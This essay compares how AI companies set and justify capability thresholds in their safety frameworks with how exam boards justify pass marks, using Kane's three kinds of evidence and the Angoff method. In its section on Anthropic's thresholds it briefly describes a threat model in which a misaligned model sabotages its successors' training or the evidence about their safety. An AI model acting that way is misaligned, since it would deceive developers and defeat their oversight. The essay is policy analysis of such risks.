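# How well AI companies justify their capability thresholds, judged by the standards used for exam pass marks

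## How pass marks on tests are justified

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company sets out how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each have one. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability (such as enough knowledge to help a novice make a biological weapon) at which the company says it will put stronger safeguards in place. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the company runs tests of what the model can do, called evaluations, and someone then decides which side of the line the results fall on. If the line is too high, the company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and if it is too low, the company takes precautions that nobody needed.

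People who design exams have worked on a similar problem since at least the 1950s. Any test used to make a decision has a cut score, or pass mark, which is the point on the score scale where the decision changes. Medicine uses cut scores too. In June 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered the body mass index at which it counts an adult as overweight from 28 to 25. For someone five feet six inches tall, the threshold fell from about 170 pounds to about 155. Michael Kane, then director of research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, recounted in The Bar Examiner (2002) that the change reclassified 29 million Americans as overweight. The institutes based it on evidence linking higher weight to illness. Kane was interested in what counts as a good enough reason for a cut score that decides who may practise law.

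### The two assumptions behind a pass mark

In papers published in 1994 and 2001, Kane distinguished the performance standard, which describes what someone who just passes can do, from the cut score, the number meant to pick out the people who fit that description. He argued that anyone defending a pass mark has to support two assumptions, that the cut score matches the performance standard and that the performance standard is reasonable for the decision at hand.

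In The Bar Examiner, Kane uses lifeguards to illustrate a performance standard. Nearly everyone will accept that a lifeguard should be able to swim out and bring back an unconscious person, but people who accept this standard can still disagree about how far the lifeguard should have to swim, how fast, and with how heavy a body. Kane thinks such disagreement is tolerable as long as the standard is clearly described. A vague description is a bigger problem, because it gives a board nothing to check a pass mark against, even roughly.

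Some descriptions of required performance are easy to defend because they follow from the job. If warehouse staff regularly lift 50-pound boxes, an employer can fairly ask applicants to lift 50 pounds, though someone may still ask how often staff lift that much and whether they have a forklift. A school-leaving exam in mathematics has no single requirement of this kind. Future physicists need calculus, while many adults need only arithmetic, and calling for "high standards" doesn't settle the level because standards can always be higher. Other standards measure something real but are only loosely connected to the danger they are meant to prevent. American police and fire departments used to set minimum heights and weights as a proxy for strength, and courts rejected these rules in a number of cases because nobody had shown a link to job performance. Later researchers studied the work itself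 and estimated the aerobic capacity needed to fight a fire. Kane concludes that a high-stakes standard needs both a real requirement behind it and a specific risk that follows when a person falls short.

### Setting a mark by the Angoff method

Licensing boards most often turn the description into a number with a method that William Angoff published in 1971. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* (Zieky and Perie) gives the steps. The organisers choose judges who know the subject and the people who take the test. The judges agree on what a borderline candidate is like, meaning one at the point where the weakest pass and the strongest fail become indistinguishable. Each judge then estimates, for every question, the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. A judge who is uneasy with probabilities can instead imagine 100 such candidates and estimate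 how many would answer correctly. Where the estimates differ widely, a judge with one of the highest and a judge with one of the lowest explain their reasoning, and all the judges may revise their estimates.

Each judge's pass mark is the sum of their estimates. If a judge's estimates for a four-question test are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the judge expects a borderline candidate to score 2 out of 4, so the pass mark is 2.

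Suppose five judges do this for a test of 100 questions, and their totals are 60, 64, 65, 66 and 70. The mean, 65, becomes the proposed pass mark. The totals differ from the mean by −5, −1, 0, 1 and 5, and the squares of these differences add up to 52. Dividing 52 by four (one less than the number of judges) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 3.6. Dividing that by the square root of five gives a standard error of 1.6. This is an estimate of how much the mean would typically vary if other panels of five, from the same pool of judges, repeated the exercise.

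With only five judges, the usual 95% interval around the mean runs from about 60.5 to 69.5, and on a real exam a large share of the candidates could score in that range. Fifteen judges with the same spread would reduce the standard error to 0.9, and Zieky and Perie cite research supporting panels of 10 to 15 judges. They also warn that a single extreme judge can shift the mean. If the judge at 70 had said 85, the mean would rise to 68 while the median stayed at 65.

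The standard error measures how stable the panel's average is, not whether 65 is the right mark. If all five judges had said 65, the standard error would be zero, but all five might still have pictured too weak a candidate. The formula also assumes that the judges reached their totals independently. Discussion tends to pull the totals together, which shrinks the standard error whether or not anyone has learned anything. Organisers often let the panel talk between rounds and show it how a proposed mark would affect the results, hoping for more agreement. According to Rogers and Ricker, this also moves the panel's view of how candidates should perform towards how they already perform.

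Zieky and Perie are wary of the method's reliance on an imaginary person. They want boards to check the result against how real test takers perform. If the two don't match, they want boards to admit that the method may not have worked and choose the mark another way.

The board does not have to adopt the panel's number. Any pass mark can lead to two errors, passing someone who should fail and failing someone who should pass, and moving the mark to reduce one increases the other. Passing an unqualified airline pilot is clearly worse than failing a qualified one, so a board could reasonably set the mark above 65. In most school subjects, people disagree about which error does more harm, and data can't settle the disagreement because it is about values.

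### Three kinds of evidence

Kane sorted the evidence for a pass mark into three kinds. Procedural evidence shows that suitable people set the mark by a suitable and documented method. Internal evidence shows that the method gives precise results that are consistent between judges and when a panel repeats it. External evidence shows that the mark agrees with information from outside the process that produced it. In *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy*, Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011) drew on Kane and others for a list of fifteen checks, of which ten are procedural, three internal and two external. They note that external evidence is generally the hardest to get, since it takes another panel, another method or another test of the same ability.

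The procedural checks begin with the panel of judges, who should be qualified and represent the people who ought to have a say. They need training in the method and a good grasp of both the test and the level they are describing. The method has to suit the purpose, and the organisers have to carry it out as designed or justify their changes. Judges should see relevant data, have a chance to revise their judgments, and be asked afterwards how confident they are. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl do not weigh these checks equally. Failing to survey the judges' confidence leaves the evidence for a pass mark incomplete, but using unqualified judges makes that evidence worthless.

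Judges' incentives also matter. In one school district that Davis-Becker and Buckendahl describe, the judges were local teachers, and the test results would reflect on them. They therefore had a motive to set the "proficient" mark low, and the question-by-question method made this possible. Zieky and Perie advise organisers to document every part of the study as though someone will have to reconstruct and defend it long after the participants have forgotten the details. They want the record to include each judge's ratings at every round and the reasons for any later adjustment by policymakers.

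The profession has written some of this into its rules, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American bodies publish jointly: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The provisions on cut scores are standards 5.21 to 5.23 in the 2014 edition and 4.19 to 4.21 in the 1999 edition. NCME's *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025) reprints the 1999 wording, in which standard 4.19 calls for clear documentation of "the rationale and procedures used for establishing cut scores". The 2014 edition is still the newest in English on the sponsors' download page, AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files*. In June 2024 the sponsors appointed a committee to revise the book, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision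 of the Standards* (2024), and at a 2026 conference session AERA and NCME were still asking their members for comments on the proposed changes.

Internal evidence includes the spread of the judges' totals and the standard error from the Angoff example. It also includes whether each judge's estimates fit how people actually did on the questions. If a judge gives borderline candidates a good chance on questions that most people get wrong, the estimates are suspect. The 1999 *Standards*, as NCME reprints them, also ask test makers to report the test's error of measurement near each cut score and to estimate what percentage of people would land in the same category if they took the test twice. Zieky and Perie point out that a test that sorts people the same way only half the time does no better than a coin toss.

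A board can gather external evidence by using a different method and checking whether it gives a similar mark. The school district tried three methods on one mathematics test, which needed three cut scores to divide students into four levels. In a version of Angoff's method, the teachers judged question by question what a student barely at each level would get right. In the contrasting groups method, each teacher sorted a class roster by students' work during the year, and the organisers put each cut score midway between the average test scores of neighbouring groups. In a simplified form of the Hofstee method, the teachers only estimated what percentage of the district's students belonged at each level.

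| Method | Cut score for Level 2 | Cut score for Level 3 | Cut score for Level 4 | Students placed in Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Hofstee | 30% | 62% | 85% | 30% |
| Angoff version | 34% | 66% | 95% | 8% |
| Contrasting groups | 48% | 63% | 77% | 42% |

The same teachers, judging the same test, would have put either 8% or 42% of students in the top level, depending on the method. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl advised the district to discount the Hofstee figures, which came from the weakest procedure, and to aim for the middle of the remaining range at the top and bottom levels. The three methods nearly agreed on Level 3, but the researchers observe that such agreement is evidence that a result is reliable, which is different from its being valid.

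Internal and external evidence can also favour different methods. In Pitoniak (2002), *Investigation of two standard setting methods for a licensure examination*, two panels of eight accountants set marks on part of the American accountancy exam by two newer methods. In the discussion method, judges said how many questions in each small group a borderline candidate would get right, then talked until they agreed on a total. In the grading method, they graded real candidates' patterns of answers on a scale from "hopeless" to "exceptional". The internal evidence favoured the grading method, because its marks were consistent between panels and the discussion method's were not, although two panels using discussion in an earlier study had come within a point of each other. The external evidence favoured the discussion method, because its marks would have produced pass rates closer to those of the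 real exam.

### Glass's objection

In 1978 the education researcher Gene Glass argued that all such standards are arbitrary, and that it is "wishful thinking to base a grand scheme on a fundamental unsolved problem". Better panels and smaller standard errors do not resolve this objection, because competence comes in degrees. If nothing in the world marks how much is enough, a careful procedure can make the pass mark more precise, but the mark will still be arbitrary.

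Several specialists replied that standards are arbitrary only in the sense that they rest on judgement, which need not be capricious. Similarly, Kane notes in The Bar Examiner that American courts use the word "arbitrary" for unreasonable and capricious decisions, not for a choice among legitimate options. The reply also reflects a change in how the field understood standard setting. On an older view, a true cut score exists and a good study estimates it. In 1993, Gregory Cizek instead used the legal idea of due process to define standard setting as "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules", a definition repeated in NCME's *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025). In the same way, a judge isn't expected to find the one correct length for a prison sentence, but one who ignores the rules or gives no reasons can expect an appeal.

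Due process alone is not enough to justify a pass mark, because a panel could follow every rule and still set a mark that protects nobody. Kane therefore also requires a link to real demands and real risks. By that test, Glass's criticism applies more to some standards than to others. A building code in an earthquake zone has to reflect the stresses that local earthquakes produce. Engineers may disagree about how large a safety margin to require, but the danger keeps their disagreement within narrow limits. The school-leaving exam has no such limits, and Kane concedes that its pass mark is "necessarily quite arbitrary". Robert Linn, another measurement specialist, wrote in 2000 that the problem was as unsolved as it had been twenty years before. Pitoniak argues that although there are no absolute criteria for validating a standard, a testing agency must still produce evidence that its own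 is reasonable.

### From exam candidates to AI models

The biggest difference between an exam and an AI evaluation is the number of cases available to study. A large exam has thousands of candidates, many of them near the pass mark. The board can examine the scores of real borderline candidates, test some of them twice, and follow those who pass into their working lives. An AI company tests a few models a year, and the harms it worries about are rare or have never happened. It has no collection of barely dangerous models to calibrate against, and no record of disasters comparable to the earthquake records that engineers use. Its judges are like an Angoff panel that has to imagine the borderline candidate without ever meeting one. Because external evidence is scarce, the justification for a threshold depends more on procedure and on a safety margin, which is a gap between the test result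 that triggers action and the level the company believes to be dangerous.

An AI company also differs from an exam candidate because it sets its own threshold. It usually runs the evaluations itself and bears the consequences if its model is found to have exceeded the threshold, so its position is much like that of the teachers in the school district.

No published study appears to have applied Kane's scheme to safety frameworks, and the outside assessors who have rated them used criteria of their own. Carried over from exams to AI models, the three kinds of evidence suggest these questions:

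- Procedural evidence: Who set the threshold, and what did they know about the danger in question? How did they get from a description of harm to the test result that triggers action, and could an outsider reconstruct the steps from what the company has published? Did anyone without a stake in releasing the model have a say?
- Internal evidence: Would the same model land on the same side of the line if the company repeated the evaluation with other tasks or other graders? How far apart are qualified judges on where the line belongs? Is the safety margin wider than the error in the test?
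- External evidence: Do other ways of measuring the same ability, such as trials of how much better people do with the model's help than without it, give the same verdict? Does the threshold correspond to anything that is known about how such harm would come about?

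## What the companies' thresholds say

Kane's objection to vague performance standards applies equally to capability thresholds, so their wording matters even before any evidence for them is considered. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have followed.

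The companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's ninth version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It still seemed to be current in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing on the company's policy page newer than an August report. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. No replacement appears to have come out by early December.

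### Anthropic: weapons and misaligned systems

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. The one on AI systems that automate research combines a description with a number. The other three are performance standards stated in words, with no score or named test.

The first threshold concerns existing chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, provided the weapon has serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic background. It does not state how much help is significant, or what testers should compare it with. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for harms on the scale of threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems, and deliberately avoids statutory definitions.

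The threshold for novel weapons is much more specific. Anthropic believes that the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind is a shortage of experts, so it asks whether a model could stand in for them. A well-resourced team using the model would have to be able to do the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it, when it would otherwise have needed to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes pin down most of the loose terms:

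- The weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more.
- A well-resourced team has, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- "A small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds.
- "Otherwise" means in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026 and said it tracked the threat better than the old one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the new version covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and omits other ways a model could help. A model might, for instance, make failed attempts so cheap that an ordinary team could afford hundreds of them. The objection is fair, but testers can at least tell what the narrower wording covers, and people can argue about it in detail.

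The third threshold is for misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies when people rely heavily on a system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for acting on its own and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

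This threshold depends partly on how people use a model. Two identical models could fall on different sides of it if one company let its model edit training code and another did not. Exams have no close equivalent, since a candidate's pass mark does not depend on the job they take afterwards. The threshold is also easy to reach, because the sabotage only has to be plausible. Anthropic accepts that the first safety case for such a system may be simple and rely mostly on what the model cannot do.

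### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High level would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level would open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. Until OpenAI has specified the safeguards for the Critical level, its guideline is to halt further development.

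In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do using the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a dangerous new threat comparable to the worst agents on the US Centers for Disease Control's list. It is also Critical if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat with no human help.

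In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 rewrite, calls this level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also raises the concern that AI could make human hackers far more effective well before it automates their work, which the emphasis on automation might miss.

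The self-improvement thresholds include the framework's clearest figure for ability. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical level can be met by an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. It can also be met if a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the company can sustain that pace for several months. A tester would still have to decide what counts as a generation. OpenAI calls this second criterion a lagging indicator, since nobody can confirm it until the faster progress has lasted for months.

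OpenAI's descriptions serve as performance standards, and it also sets numbers that resemble cut scores. Every model covered by the framework goes through automated evaluations before release. For each evaluation, OpenAI chooses in advance an "indicative threshold", a level of performance suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. The framework doesn't give these values. An internal group weighs the scores with all the other evidence and can ask for deeper research before it decides, so the threshold does not settle the matter as an exam's pass mark does.

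Even a detailed threshold can become looser when a company applies it. OpenAI's text for the Critical cyber level calls for working exploits of previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, without human intervention. In September 2026, when OpenAI judged that its Astra model met the threshold, its *Path to Astra* explained that, given the right tools and access, the model could find unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems and work out how to attack them "without a person guiding each step". This paraphrase omits severity levels and critical systems, and its wording allows for a person who guides some of the steps. Any plain-language summary loses some detail. The changes here all make the threshold easier to meet, so they err on the side of caution, but they also suggest that the original wording was hard to apply literally.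 The standard of proof can shift too. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported only that the company could not rule out this level of ability.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI

The other wordings described here come from versions published in 2025, and later versions may differ. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, in the company's reference scenarios, it gives people with low or medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The cyber level has a similar form. Both are performance standards expressed in words, and they depend heavily on what "severe" means.

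Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts with catastrophic outcomes that the company wants to prevent, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network or the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, the framework describes threat scenarios that could cause it. A model is at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta cannot reduce the risk. A model that gives significant help without making a scenario possible counts as high risk, one level down.

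The word "uniquely" makes Meta's threshold depend on what other companies release. If a competitor releases a model that could do the same damage, Meta's own model is arguably no longer unique and so no longer critical, even though it is exactly as capable as before. This is partly reasonable, since withholding a model prevents little harm when attackers can easily get an equivalent. But if every company used the same test, each could cite the others' models as grounds for not treating its own as critical.

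Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* of February 2025 is closer to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Its weapons threshold describes a model that can give a non-expert enough interactive, expert-level instruction to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. The instruction has to be a "material uplift" over other publicly available research and tools. This baseline rises as better tools become public.

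xAI uses more numbers than the rest. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 concentrates on malicious uses that carry a real risk of more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also sets two conditions for deployment. The model should answer fewer than one in twenty requests for restricted information, and it should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

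The MASK condition is a number tied to a named test, the form most like an exam's cut score. Neither condition measures dangerous ability, so a model that could design a weapon would pass if it refused often enough. The protection from refusals also depends on how many times an attacker tries. If a model answers 4% of restricted requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 60 times has about a 91% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one phrasing will probably refuse similar ones, but a pass rate on single requests is still hard to translate into a level of danger.

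### What a tester still has to decide

To judge whether a model gives novices "meaningful" or "significant" help with a biological weapon, a tester first has to choose what to compare it with. Suppose novices complete 10% of a set of laboratory tasks using the tools of 2021, 30% using AI models that are already public, and 35% using the new model. The new model then adds 25 percentage points over the 2021 tools, but five over the models people can already use.

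OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for its High biological threshold, and Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline for its novel weapons threshold. A fixed year stops a threshold from rising as each generation of models becomes the baseline for the next. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons has no baseline year, so two competent testers could reach opposite verdicts from the same results without either misreading the policy.

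The tester also has to decide what to measure. OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of completing each stage alone and a 70% chance with the model's help, and that success at one stage does not affect the others. The chance of completing all five rises from 0.5⁵, or about 3%, to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model multiplies the chance of completing each stage by 1.4 and the chance of completing the whole project by more than five.

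Now suppose that release is so difficult that a novice has only a 5% chance of managing it, with or without help. With help, the chance of completing the whole project rises from 0.3% to 1.2%, which is almost a fourfold increase but less than one percentage point. That will alarm someone who measures significance by ratios but may not alarm someone who measures it by differences. A tester can't determine from the words "meaningful" or "significantly" which measure to use.

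An Angoff panel would have to agree on who the imaginary person is before starting. In the frameworks, someone with a "basic technical background" could be a biology graduate with two years of laboratory experience or a software engineer with none, and the same model might help one of them a great deal and the other hardly at all. The cyber thresholds are similarly unclear about targets. A "reasonably hardened" target might be a small firm that installs its updates or a bank with a full-time security team.

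Some of this vagueness is unavoidable. A company that published an exact task list would help attackers and tempt its own staff to train models around the list. Companies could still word their thresholds more precisely without giving anything dangerous away, as Anthropic does in its footnotes to the novel-weapons threshold. For example, they could specify a comparison year, a budget and a level of education.

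### A death toll is not a level of ability

Several frameworks give large, definite figures for the size of a disaster. These are not cut scores, because they don't specify how good at biology or hacking a model has to be before such a disaster becomes too likely. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's framework uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. Anthropic uses the consequences of COVID-19 as its yardstick for novel weapons.

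Calculating the extra deaths that a model causes in an average year takes several estimates. The total is roughly the number of groups that attempt an attack, times the increase in each group's chance of success, times the deaths from a successful attack. If ten groups try each year, the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people, the expected increase is 10 × 0.009 × 10,000, or 900 deaths a year. With two groups, it is 180.

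To derive a capability threshold from a harm figure, a company would therefore need to estimate how many people want to do such a thing and how often they fail now. It would also need a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets out this calculation alongside its thresholds. Both companies instead use the harm figures to decide which threats are serious enough to include in their frameworks.

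### Why these risks, and why these levels

OpenAI is the most explicit about how it chooses what to track. A capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
2. Measurable: evaluations exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
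3. Severe: the harm could reach the scale in OpenAI's definition.
4. Net new: people could not already bring it about at that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it has begun.

OpenAI used these criteria to drop persuasion from the framework and to reclassify nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for further research. It explained that researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The second criterion has a weakness, because a real danger that is hard to measure gets no threshold until someone finds a way to test for it. OpenAI partly makes up for this by continuing to study such risks and naming possible responses to them.

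The five criteria explain why OpenAI tracks biology, but not why it sets each threshold at a particular level. For example, they don't explain why it sets the High threshold at novices with a basic relevant background instead of complete beginners or experienced biologists. OpenAI's reasons for the levels are in the harms it lists beside each threshold. Help for novices would make terrorist attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent. New agents could kill millions, and society has few defences against them. These are good reasons for having two levels, but they would support a slightly higher or lower threshold just as well.

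A few thresholds come with a reason for their level. OpenAI deliberately sets the High level for self-improvement below the point of real danger, to allow time to build the security and do the safety research that the Critical level will require. Anthropic bases its novel-weapons threshold on its belief that the main obstacle is a shortage of experts. If that belief is right, the threshold belongs at the point where a model can replace an expert, just as the weight of the boxes determines the pass mark on a lifting test for warehouse staff. Google DeepMind gives a general rule of the same kind. It identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and sets each level at the minimum ability a model would need for that path.

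Anthropic has also admitted to setting a threshold without such a reason. Under its first policy, a model's ability to survive and replicate without human help triggered stronger safeguards. In its 2024 change notes, Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer believed the ability, at the level it had chosen, justified those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing.

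| Company | Threshold | Form | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Words | Individuals and small teams could become more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Words, with examples for team, budget and comparison year | Scarce expertise is the main barrier |
| Anthropic | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Words, covering use as well as ability | Sabotage could raise the odds of a later catastrophe |
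| OpenAI | High, biology and cybersecurity | Words, plus test levels outside the framework | Existing routes to severe harm become easier |
| OpenAI | High, self-improvement | Words, compared with 2024 | Leaves time to prepare for Critical |
| OpenAI | Critical, all areas | Words, plus a fivefold speed-up for self-improvement | New routes to severe harm with no precedent |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Critical Capability Levels for weapons and cyber | Words | Minimum ability needed for a path to severe harm |
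| Meta (2025) | Critical | Words, tied to listed outcomes | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophe |
| Amazon (2025) | Weapons | Words | Help beyond what public tools provide |
| xAI (2025) | Deployment conditions | Numbers, one tied to a named test | Prevent misuse and dishonest behaviour |

### Anthropic's move to a "strong argument"

Anthropic's policy used to work more like an exam. Its first version specified evaluations in advance and called for a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and a threshold. A model that crossed a threshold needed a set package of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Most models needed ASL-2, and a model that could help people make biological weapons needed the stricter ASL-3.

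Anthropic first dropped the fixed tests, replacing them in October 2024 with a requirement to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too quickly for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, because nobody could predict so precisely how a model's abilities would grow. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one area had never been designed to establish the buffer.

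Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in 2025, still grouped safeguards into packages. The company could release a model that was well below the existing thresholds, or one that had passed them if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that those safeguards were enough.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, removed the fixed packages of safeguards for future levels of ability. It now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. For non-novel weapons, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using the company's products or by stealing the model. The policy suggests which safeguards this will probably require, but developers can make the case in other ways.

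One of several reasons Anthropic gave for the change was that the thresholds had turned out to be much harder to apply than it expected. In the post that introduced the new version, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous either. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because better models had come out by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it found that its uncertainty gave other companies and governments little reason to act.

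Another reason was that the later safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security able to stop the most capable state hackers does not yet exist and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined its later levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

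The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strong arguments are part of the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans are more modest. For non-novel weapons, it will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects to meet the industry recommendation as well but does not guarantee it. For novel weapons, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, while the industry recommendation calls for security that could withstand well-resourced attackers.

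A pass mark separates two decisions whose consequences are known in advance. Under the new policy, Anthropic uses the threshold to determine when a subject needs a serious safety case, and the important judgement comes later, when someone decides whether the case is strong enough. This is closer to examining a doctoral thesis than to marking a licensing exam. Thesis examiners have no cut score, but they can compare a thesis with earlier ones, and the candidate does not decide whether to pass. AI safety cases have hardly any precedents, and Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

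Anthropic's tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. With an argument about risk, a company can still explain why its model is safe to release when the tests leave that unclear. The argument can include the safeguards, the likely attackers and the uncertainty in the tests, all of which affect how much harm to expect from a model.

This change makes it harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's compliance. Anyone could have checked whether a listed safeguard was in place, but reasonable people can disagree indefinitely about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate, preferably backed by regulation. The word "significantly", which made the old thresholds hard to apply, is now part of what the argument has to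 prove.

GovAI judged that it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also judged that the effect of the rewrite will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond. The rewrite keeps some fixed consequences, nearly all of them tied to the threshold for automated research. If a model crosses that threshold and Anthropic withholds important parts of its risk assessment from the public, an outside reviewer must examine the full version. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can make the strong argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

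## Procedural evidence: who set the thresholds and what record they left

An exam board can usually produce a report on how it chose a pass mark, including who the judges were, their instructions, each judge's estimates in each round, and who adopted the result. AI companies also publish records, but mostly about later decisions. Their frameworks specify who approves the wording of a threshold and who decides whether a model has reached it. They contain very little about how anyone chose where to set the threshold.

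Good approval procedures can't fill that gap. A board can follow every rule and still adopt a threshold that unqualified people drew up, and a careful committee can test a model against a threshold that is too high or too low. Most of the procedural checks that Davis-Becker and Buckendahl list for a pass mark concern the judges and their method, which are the two things the companies disclose least about.

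### Anthropic's chain of approval

Anthropic's chief executive proposes changes to the policy together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for putting it into practice. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic promises to publish each new version, with a list of changes, on or before the day it takes effect.

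Readers can therefore find out who is answerable for Anthropic's thresholds, but the policy doesn't explain who drafts them, what the drafters need to know about weapons or AI research, what question they try to answer, or what happens if they disagree. Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to document how it chooses which threats to assess. Explaining that choice doesn't explain the thresholds, just as an exam board could explain why it tests pharmacology and still have no reason for a pass mark of 65.

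Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose the thresholds and also make the final decision on whether the company has assessed a model's risks properly. Before they decide, internal specialists draft the Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment. After deciding, they send the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

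Anthropic has rules for choosing outside reviewers of a Risk Report. Reviewers must have experience of dangerous-capability testing and know how such tests can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid, no financial interest in Anthropic, and no close personal ties to anyone who works there. The Trust must approve the choice, and Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. These rules resemble those an exam board would use to pick judges, but they apply to the people who review a finished report, not to those who set the thresholds. The Trust gained the power to ask for such a review in April 2026. Mowshowitz noted that it had not used that power for the August report, and thought it should do so next time.

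About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its procedures. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the board approved a new threshold without asking whether the threshold was sensible.

### OpenAI's advisory group

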